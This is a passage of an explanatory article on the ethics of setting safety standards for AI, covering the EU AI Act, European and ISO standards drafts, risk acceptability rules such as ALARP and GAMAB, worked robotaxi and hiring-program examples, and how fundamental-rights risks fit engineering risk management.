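# Ethical issues in setting safety standards for intelligent systems

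## What is a safety standard for AI, and what does it do?

A safety standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out how safe a product must be, or how its maker must work, and how the maker can show that it has met these requirements. Such standards have long existed for plugs, lifts, toys and pacemakers, and committees now write them for artificial intelligence. An AI standard may require a company to test its system on data representative of the people it will judge, to keep logs of its actions, or to give an operator a way to stop it. A standard is not binding on its own, but companies follow standards because customers expect it, because public buyers require it in contracts, or because a law gives some advantage to those who do.

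The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on AI called SC 42. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up their own joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was working on 35, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government. Experts from companies, universities and civil society draft the standards, joining through their national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in Britain. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, some outside the EU, and each member must adopt a finished European standard unchanged as its national standard. The bodies sell most of these texts. DIN (2026), for example, charges from €173.40 for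 a copy of the European draft on AI risk management.

### Hazard, harm, risk and residual risk

Safety engineers use words such as "hazard", "harm" and "risk" in narrow senses, which a robot lawnmower can illustrate. The spinning blade is a hazard, a possible source of harm. A hazardous situation arises when a person comes within reach of the hazard, as when a child runs barefoot across the lawn. If the blade cuts the child's foot, the cut is the harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity, so a rare deep wound and a frequent scratch can both count as serious risks, depending on how the maker weighs probability against severity. To reduce the risk, the maker sets the blade further back under the housing, adds a sensor that stops the motor when the machine tilts, and prints a warning in the manual. The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk.

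Protective measures rarely reduce risk to zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unprotected mower has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a serious cut, and that protective measures reduce this to 1 in 1,000,000. With 500,000 mowers in use, the expected number of serious cuts falls from 50 a year to one every two years. Each owner's risk is tiny, but the maker can be fairly confident that the product will eventually injure somebody. The maker therefore needs a rule for deciding whether that is tolerable, which engineers call a risk acceptability criterion. This is why product safety standards treat safety as the absence of *unacceptable* risk, as a note in CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the European draft on logging, explains. The definition of "safe" therefore includes a value judgement about which risks are acceptable.

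JTC 21's drafts extend the old vocabulary by defining harm as injury or damage to people's health "or interference with fundamental rights", meaning the rights that the EU Charter protects, such as privacy and non-discrimination. Interference counts even when the person affected never notices it. In a program that ranks job applications, the hazard might be that the program has learnt from an employer's past decisions to mark down people with career breaks. The hazardous situation arises when the employer runs real applications through the program, and the harm is a discriminatory rejection that the applicant may never be able to trace to its cause.

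### From the AI Act to the CE mark

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main law that relies on such standards. It bans a small number of practices, places its heaviest safety duties on "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure that some other systems are AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one, such as software in a medical device. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing.

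EU legislators built the AI Act on their usual model for product safety, the New Legislative Framework. Under this model, the law states essential requirements in general terms, and standards bodies work out the technical detail.

The company that sells the program for ranking job applications under its own name is the provider, and the employer who uses it is the deployer. Since hiring is on the list, the provider must meet Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These articles are worded broadly. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, but doesn't specify how much they must see or how fast they must be able to act. A provider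 relying only on the Act would have to guess how much testing is enough.

Harmonised standards are European standards that the standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, to support an EU law and reduce guesswork in following it. The Commission asked for AI standards in ten areas, from data quality to conformity assessment. A working group writes a draft, which national standards bodies then release for public comment, a stage called the enquiry. The draft then normally goes to a formal vote before publication.

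The logging draft shows how detailed the requirements are. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Under the draft, the provider must work out which events would help to analyse a hazardous situation, monitor the product after sale, or supervise it in daily use. If the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the provider must also keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. An applicant who learns a year later why an employer turned her down could depend on that clause for evidence, but only if the provider had classed a lost job as irreversible harm.

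A published standard gains legal effect only once the Commission has checked it against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities. They must treat the provider's product as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption does not apply to articles that the standard leaves out. Companies may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show, article by article, that their own methods are good enough.

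The next step is conformity assessment, the check that the product meets the requirements. The Act allows the provider of a hiring program to do this itself before the program goes on sale, by examining its own quality management system, technical documentation and design process. Many medical devices, by contrast, go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves if they have applied harmonised standards, and must otherwise go to a notified body, so the use of a standard can determine who checks these systems as well as what they are checked for.

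The provider of the hiring program then signs an EU declaration of conformity, registers the program in an EU database and adds the CE mark, in digital form if there is no physical product. For a product like this one, the mark means the company itself has declared that it complied with EU law, though buyers often read it as official approval. Public control comes mainly afterwards, when market surveillance authorities can demand documents, order corrections or take a product off the market.

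### Standards for organisations, assessments and products

ISO/IEC 42001, an AI standard published in 2023, applies to organisations rather than products. Much of the confusion about what an AI standard guarantees comes from treating all standards as product standards. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. An outside auditor can certify the company, and a companion document, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. The certificate is evidence that, when the auditor visited, the company had these processes in place for the activities the certificate names. It is not evidence that a hiring program, for example, makes few errors, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on a program's errors.

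BSI keeps a record of the original proposal for an AI management standard, evidently the project that became ISO/IEC 42001. According to the proposal, consumers could rely on certification to increase their trust in products and services that use AI. A consumer who does so is trusting the company's management practices. Those practices may well make good products more likely, but the certificate cannot show that they did so for a particular product or service.

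The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the AI Act because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. JTC 21 wrote a new standard, EN 18286, instead. Both standards apply to organisations, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own objectives for AI. In the draft of CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), quality means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, and the relevant risks are those to the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people.

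ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, describes how to assess and document the effects a system could have on individuals, groups and society, and when to repeat the assessment. For the hiring program, a good assessment would identify applicants with disabilities or career breaks as people at particular risk, and record what the provider intends to do about it. The document offers guidance rather than requirements, so an auditor can't certify a system against it. A completed assessment shows that somebody asked the questions, but not that the answers were right or that anyone acted on them. Nor does it show that the system is safe, since an excellent assessment may conclude that the system is dangerous.

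Only a product standard sets requirements for the system itself. JTC 21's logging draft does this in part, so an assessor can open the hiring program and check whether it records the events it should. This gives the most direct assurance about a system, but only for the properties the standard covers and the version the assessor examined. A program with perfect logs can still rank people unfairly. One that performs well on one employer's applicants may do badly on another's, and an update can change its behaviour, which is why the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Numerical limits are also much harder to write for AI than for a kettle, since the same error rate may be harmless in one use and intolerable in another. JTC 21's draft on risk management therefore prescribes how a provider must find and reduce the risks of its product, but does not set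 an acceptable level of risk.

### Where the European standards stand

The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote, with comments from the enquiry held for the next version of the standard. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

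So far one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has become a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its harmonised status from 14 October. The drafts closest to the ethical questions are still in progress.

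| Document | Subject | Stage at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry stage; DIN took German comments until 11 November |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry stage; CEN submitted the draft on 28 May |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Enquiry stage; DIN took German comments until 7 October |
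| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft issued; the edition that DIN lists bears the date November 2026 |

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU amended the law to postpone them, partly because the standards were missing. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

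Even the new dates leave providers little time to prepare. CEN plans to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard takes as long, providers of hiring programs will have roughly three months to work with the cited text before their duties begin. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It directs providers of those models to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

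Writing these documents requires taking positions on ethical questions. According to BSI's summary, the risk management draft leaves each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, which raises the question of how much risk a standard may let a company accept on other people's behalf. It is also unclear whether an interference with someone's rights can be measured on the same scale as a cut foot, and who should bear the remaining risk when the people who profit from a system are not the people it may harm. A standard on bias has to define which differences between groups count as unfair, and one on human oversight has to specify what a person must be able to understand and stop, and how much attention to expect of that person. When a system that met every clause injures someone, a court or a regulator will have to decide who is responsible. Some requirements conflict. For example,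 detailed logs help investigators but expose the private lives of the people in them. The most capable general-purpose models may raise all of these problems in another form. Another question is who should make these decisions. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

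## How much risk may a standard accept?

Committees that write safety standards have a guide, known as Guide 51. Its current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Measuring how often a robot lawnmower cuts somebody is therefore not enough to establish whether the mower is safe. The same definition of tolerable risk was already in the Guide's 1999 edition, the source for Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary.

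The Guide treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" risk as synonyms. It lists factors that can help determine the acceptable level, including the values of society, what is achievable, whether the product suits its purpose, and cost. Committees should review the level when new technology makes improvements affordable. They should also avoid the word "safe" where they can, and write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

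A law that promised absolute safety would be hard to obey. A self-driving car can avoid all risk only by staying parked, so its developers have to trade some safety for mobility. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), a paper on the regulation of automated driving, warns that rules based on an absolute notion of safety leave developers unsure what the law allows and could keep the technology off the road.

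The Guide's definition does not specify whose values count when people disagree. It also does not separate what people accept from what they have good reason to accept, a distinction that *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), a paper on the residual risks of AI, treats as crucial. Applicants may put up with an unfair hiring program only because they don't know that an employer uses one. The car industry's definition goes a little further by referring to "valid societal moral concepts", which implies that some popular attitudes might not be valid, but it does not specify who decides which ones are.

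### How much evidence is enough?

Value judgments come in again when an assessor decides whether a product has met the limit. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Most people would want much better evidence about the drug. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

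Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. That may be a good answer for a researcher, but it doesn't help an assessor, who has to decide whether a product can go on sale.

In "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument by showing that such choices also arise while scientists are still gathering evidence. Her main case was research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours raises more false alarms, while leaving them out misses more real dangers. Testers of a hiring program face the same problem, because they must decide whether rejecting a borderline applicant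 counts as an error before they can calculate an error rate.

The less risk a standard accepts, the more testing it takes to show that a system complies. Suppose a standard requires the camera on a robot lawnmower to miss a person less than once in 1,000 encounters. If the camera's true failure rate is *p*, the probability that it misses nobody in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a camera with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of 3,000 trials without a miss is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and for a worse camera it is even lower. After 3,000 trials without a miss, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, *n* trials without a failure support a limit of about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials without a miss.

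The committee doesn't have to use 95% confidence. If it worries more about injured children, it could ask for 99%, which takes about 4,600 trials without a miss. But the stricter test also rejects more good cameras. A camera that misses once in 2,000 encounters fails half as often as the standard allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a miss, and a 10% chance of passing 4,600. The committee could reduce both kinds of error by allowing a few misses in a much longer test, but the extra trials would cost more. It can use statistics to work out how often each kind of error will happen, but it still has to decide how many delayed products it would accept to prevent one child's injury.

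The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand trials on one sunny lawn are little evidence of how the camera performs at dusk, or when a child is wearing green. This matters a great deal for AI systems, because their performance can change sharply when conditions differ from those in the training data.

### Rules for setting the limit

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes three basic approaches that regulators take to risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An equity-based approach gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, and so sets a maximum risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. A utility-based approach compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. A technology-based approach requires only that a company use state-of-the-art controls.

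HSE found faults in all three approaches. Equity-based limits can push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases. Utility-based rules set no limit on the risk to any one person. Technology-based rules, taken literally, would require furniture factories to install the clean-air equipment used in medicines plants. HSE therefore combines the three in its own framework, setting an upper limit on risk and comparing costs and benefits below it.

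The comparison follows the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which has its roots in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. As a formula, the employer must adopt a measure unless *C* > *d* × *B*, where *C* is the cost of the measure, *B* is the value of the harm it would prevent, and *d* is a number greater than 1. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would set *d* at 1. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, *d* can rise with the size of the risk, but no simple formula gives the answer. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

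HSE's numerical limits came out of a dispute over nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said that public opinion should underlie them. The table compares the limits with some actual death rates that HSE gave in 2001.

| Annual risk of death | What the figure describes |
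|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society" |
| 1 in 12,984 | Actual rate in British farming, forestry and related work, 1999/2000 |
| 1 in 21,438 | Actual rate in construction, 1999/2000 |
| 1 in 388,565 | Actual rate in the service sector, 1999/2000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Level below which HSE regards a risk as broadly acceptable |
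| 1 in 1,510,000 | Actual rate for the public from gas use, 1994/95 to 1998/99 |

A risk between the upper limit and one in a million is tolerable only if it brings benefits and the employer has made it as low as reasonably practicable. Below one in a million, the employer must still take reasonably practicable precautions.

HSE calls the limits guidelines and admits that they "rarely bite", since most industries do far better. They also cover only death, and public concern can override them. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for adventure activities. It did so although the historical risk of death was low, because people expect great care from organisations that look after the young. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

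French railway engineers use a rule called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), or GAMAB. *Different types of risk analysis* (2018), a blog post on safety-critical software, explains that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing equivalent. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a stricter version, which requires the new system to be safer, and describes how to estimate the risk of a self-driving car. The assessor takes each traffic scenario the car is likely to meet, multiplies how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and the severity of the injuries, and adds up the results.

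GAMAB rests on the ethical idea that progress should not leave society worse off. The rule is attractive because it needs no theory of how much a life is worth. But it is only as good as the existing system used for comparison. A hiring program would pass if it discriminated as much as the employer's previous managers did. And because the rule applies to overall risk, it permits a system that protects some people better while endangering others more.

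Another rule, minimum endogenous mortality, compares a new technology with the risk of death that people face anyway. The usual baseline, from the European railway standard EN 50126, is the death rate of the age group least likely to die, which is 2 in 10,000 a year for children between about 5 and 15 in developed countries. A new system may add no more than a twentieth of that to anyone's risk, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The rule is equity-based because it gives every person a claim not to have technology add noticeably to their risk of dying, however useful it is to others. The choice of baseline matters a good deal. HSE compares risks with the average over a whole lifetime, about 1 in 100 a year, which makes an added risk of 1 in 100,000 look 50 times smaller. The allowance also applies to each system separately, so a person surrounded by many new systems could face a considerable increase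 in risk.

European law on medical devices requires more than ALARP, at least on paper. Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible". The rule has moral appeal because a company that could have prevented an injury should not be able to use the expense of prevention as an excuse. But it has no obvious stopping point, because a designer can always add another alarm or run another test.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes what happened when the Commission enforced a literal reading of "as far as possible". In 2010 it objected that ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, treated the phrase much like ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). ISO then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk without regard to cost. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer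 knew where a manufacturer could stop. Some consultants told clients to keep calculating costs but to record them in a separate document. The EU has since softened the rule so that a manufacturer need not reduce a risk further if doing so would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. For example, an electrosurgical tool with less power would accidentally burn fewer patients, but it would no longer do its job.

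Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that the law already judges human drivers by the "careful and competent" standard. The Act extends to machines the duty of care that people owe one another on the road. The standard is higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

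The government published its ten draft principles in June 2026, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). Most describe behaviour: vehicles should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and take special care around people at most risk. One is that vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the government planned to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA).

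Some people had asked for a number instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government declined, mainly because too few self-driving vehicles are on British roads to produce statistically significant results. An operator would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles (by the rule of three). Research by the American robotaxi company Waymo, which *Automated vehicles* cites, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. That was enough to find 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers, but deaths are much rarer. The government is therefore assuming that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will also crash as rarely as careful drivers. This is plausible, but a machine may make mistakes that no careful human would, and only the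 annual monitoring that the Act requires will show whether the assumption holds.

### Two rules, one robotaxi

These rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same product. Suppose a fleet of robotaxis drives 100 million kilometres a year in a city of 200,000 people. Human taxi drivers would kill an average of one person a year over the same distance, while the robotaxis kill one every two years. The fleet passes GAMAB because it halves the number of deaths.

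Now suppose that an extra sensor would cost £400,000 a year for the whole fleet and prevent 0.3 deaths a year. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million for such calculations, which would make the sensor worth £300,000 a year, too little to justify it under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the operator would probably still have to fit it, because a cost one third higher than the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. Without the sensor, the fleet would probably fail ALARP even though it passes GAMAB.

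The disagreement can also run the other way. Imagine a fleet that causes 1.2 deaths a year, whose operator has already taken every reasonably practicable precaution. GAMAB rejects it for being more dangerous than human drivers. ALARP might accept it if it brought enough benefit, for instance to people who cannot drive. The average resident's risk of death would be about 1 in 167,000 a year, far below HSE's upper limit for the public. (Minimum endogenous mortality would accept both fleets.)

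GAMAB compares the robotaxi with the drivers it replaces, while ALARP compares it with the better robotaxi the operator could have built. Choosing between these rules means deciding what a company owes the public. If human drivers are very dangerous, GAMAB lets the company leave out the sensor and keep most of the savings. ALARP makes the company pay for the sensor, but it may permit a new technology that kills more people than the old one.

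### How safe do people want machines to be?

If tolerable risk depends on society's values, one could ask people how much risk they would accept. Their answers suggest that most want a self-driving car to be clearly safer than a human driver, but they disagree on how much safer.

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 residents of the Chinese city of Tianjin for "How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?" (2019). Respondents would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if the vehicles were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) offered a partial explanation for this. Most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is merely safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

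The British evidence supports the same conclusion. When the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on self-driving vehicles, every respondent agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on whether the benchmark should be a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or the average driver. *Automated vehicles* reports that in a later government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it. Several critics wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one.

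People who answer consultations are not a random sample of the public, and many have a professional interest in the outcome. The government therefore commissioned six workshops in three places, where members of the public could discuss the question at length. Participants gave the "careful and competent" standard moderate support, and liked it better once they understood it was above the average driver's level. Many still found the phrase ambiguous. They preferred to describe good driving by behaviour rather than statistics, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. A separate survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support.

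The government kept the lower standard anyway. It argued that nobody had defined a higher one in measurable terms, that a draft UN regulation uses the same benchmark, and that stricter rules would delay vehicles that could save lives. The last argument is serious, though its strength depends on how much safer the first vehicles turn out to be. A government can therefore know roughly what the public wants and still have reasons to set a different limit.

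Junietz, Steininger and Winner derived acceptable risk levels for automated driving from those in other fields. They concluded that the level varies with the group of people affected and with the share of automated vehicles on the road, so a single survey figure would not settle how much risk a standard may accept. All these findings also concern traffic, where people have a lifetime of experience, and they offer little guidance on how many wrong rejections applicants would tolerate from a hiring program.

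### What the AI Act leaves to providers

Article 9 of the AI Act combines elements of several of these rules. The version in force since July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". They must control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. Both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". A provider therefore can't defend a dangerous system by showing that nobody could have made it safer. It must also assess the hazards together, since many small risks may add up to a large one.

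The Act does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, and, as *Acceptable Misalignment* points out, it does not fully determine the principles for making that judgement. Providers must test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand, but Article 9 sets no threshold or confidence level. In practice, the provider makes the first judgement. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a paper on the Act's accuracy requirement, notes that in most cases the provider may also assess its own conformity.

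*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 9 into a list of questions for companies that build hiring tools on large language models. The questions include how the provider defines "acceptable residual risk", what risk remains for each hazard and overall, and why the provider considers those risks acceptable. Article 9 does not specify what kind of justification to give. A provider might answer that its program wrongly rejects fewer qualified applicants than human recruiters do, which is a GAMAB argument, or that any further improvement would cost far more than it was worth, which is closer to ALARP.

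The Commission's original proposal of 2021 was stricter. It required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and left out the qualification about benefits that medical device law contains. During the negotiations, Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable. Providers would not know when they had done enough and, like some makers of medical devices, would be tempted to consider costs in secret. They would probably cite the "state of the art" to justify stopping, a term vague enough to mean whatever large companies currently do. Those companies change their practices for commercial reasons. Google, for example, had announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept so as not to fall behind OpenAI.

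Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred an open test of reasonableness, weighted towards caution, and suggested ALARP as a possible compromise. They took seriously the main objection, which is that such a test requires technologists to make difficult value judgements before anyone has used the system, and that commercial providers have an interest in settling every doubt in favour of lower costs. The wording "as far as possible" at least signals that the regulator will not tolerate carelessness. They answered that under any rule, risk reduction has to stop somewhere, and that a company should give its reasons openly rather than hide them behind a rule that nobody follows literally. The history of medical devices supports them. But openness only helps if somebody outside the company reads the reasons and can reject them.

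The final Act adopted the European Parliament's phrase "technically feasible", but not its requirement that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable or its reference to involving experts and external stakeholders. This leaves it unclear how far providers may take cost into account. Read alone, "technically feasible" excludes cost, since a measure can be feasible but extremely expensive. But Article 9 also covers only those risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information, and it calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures. A provider could argue from these phrases that the law does not require an extremely expensive measure with little effect, but authorities and courts have not yet settled the question.

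A harmonised standard could have filled the gap, but JTC 21's draft on risk management, prEN 18228, leaves providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), "does not specify acceptable risk levels", wording that closely follows ISO 14971, the medical device standard. Clause 4.4 covers these criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. Annex D, which is informative and so adds no requirements, covers the objective evidence for establishing them, and Annex C covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

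An objective criterion still requires a judgment about how much risk to accept. For example, a provider could decide that its hiring program may wrongly reject at most 1 in 100 qualified applicants. This criterion is objective in the sense that two competent testers could measure the rate and agree on whether the program meets it. But no measurement shows that the limit should be 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000. Evidence about how human recruiters perform, or what rejected applicants lose, can inform that choice but cannot settle it. The draft also tells providers to consider the state of the art, which it defines as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice". That may help to identify a provider that has fallen behind its competitors, but it is less useful when the whole industry accepts too much risk.

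Committees have good reasons to leave out the numbers. No single limit would suit both a program that ranks job applicants and one that controls machinery. Even for deaths, which are relatively easy to count, HSE warns against treating its figures as rigid benchmarks. A fixed number can also become a target, so a company that reaches it stops improving its product even when the next improvement would be cheap. And the provider usually knows its system better than a committee does. ISO/IEC Guide 51 allows for this by letting a committee either assess specific, known hazards itself or leave the assessment to the companies that use the standard. ISO 14971 is one of its examples of the second approach.

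The case against letting providers choose the limit is that they profit from a generous one while other people bear the risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes a similar complaint, that a car industry white paper seems to give developers "an outsized vote" because it counts a risk as acceptable when it is acceptable to the developer and also meets legal and social criteria. Under a loose standard, one provider of hiring programs could allow 1 wrongful rejection in 1,000 and a competitor 1 in 20, and both could claim to conform. How far prEN 18228 prevents this will depend on how tightly clause 4.4 limits the provider's choice. If the Commission cites the standard, a weak clause would do more damage than no clause, because authorities would have to presume that both companies had met the legal requirements the standard covers.

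The medical precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the approach JTC 21 borrowed from ISO 14971 works best when a notified body can question the maker's criteria, and many AI products will not face that check.

A standard can be useful without fixing a number for acceptable risk. It could require every provider to use the same rule, such as ALARP with its test of gross disproportion, and to explain the result to the people affected. It could also set limits for a few well-understood uses and leave the rest open. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted regulators to issue guidance on acceptable risk, with input from affected groups. Companies can keep some discretion under such an arrangement, as they do in Britain. Employers there decide which precautions are reasonably practicable, but HSE's inspectors can disagree, and a minister decides whether a self-driving vehicle may use the roads.

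## Can risks to fundamental rights be handled like risks of injury?

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, providers must manage risks to fundamental rights by the same procedure as risks to health and safety. The provider identifies a possible harm, estimates its probability and severity, reduces the risk, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers developed this procedure for machines that can cut, burn or crush people. JTC 21 has kept the procedure, and CEN-CENELEC describes prEN 18228 as resting on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management".

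Many lawyers doubt that the procedure suits privacy, dignity or non-discrimination. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that product safety and fundamental rights are separate traditions of EU law with different structures, and that combining them can fail if nobody allows for the differences. In an earlier abstract, they called the Act "a legal medley" that risks protecting both safety and rights too little.

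Public benefits make a good test case. FRA's *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's rights agency, lists them among the sensitive areas where AI can profoundly affect people's rights. Suppose, with invented figures, that a welfare agency buys a program that searches claimants' tax, housing and bank records for signs of fraud. The program screens 200,000 people a year and wrongly flags 1,000 of them. The agency asks all 1,000 for more documents and suspends payments to 50 of them for three months while it investigates.

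### A fraud detector, step by step

The provider must first identify the harms. A suspended payment is easy to recognise as one because the claimant loses money. But the program has also searched the records of the other 199,000 people, most of whom will never notice. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, warn that methods built around damage tend to count only economic and medical losses, and so overlook intrusions like this one. JTC 21's draft avoids this by counting any interference with a right as harm. Under that definition, however, the program harms everyone it screens by interfering with their privacy, so the probability of that harm is 100% and only its severity is left to estimate.

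The probability of a wrongful flag depends on what counts as one event. A given honest claimant has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of being wrongly flagged this year, and about a 5% chance over ten years if each year is independent. The chance that the program wrongly flags somebody this year is practically 100%. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns that providers may choose whichever interpretation suits them, which it calls "risk hacking". A provider could also collect as little data as possible and then treat any unrecorded harm as having a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. That would help with injury risks, such as those from lawnmowers, as well as with risks to rights, because both have these problems.

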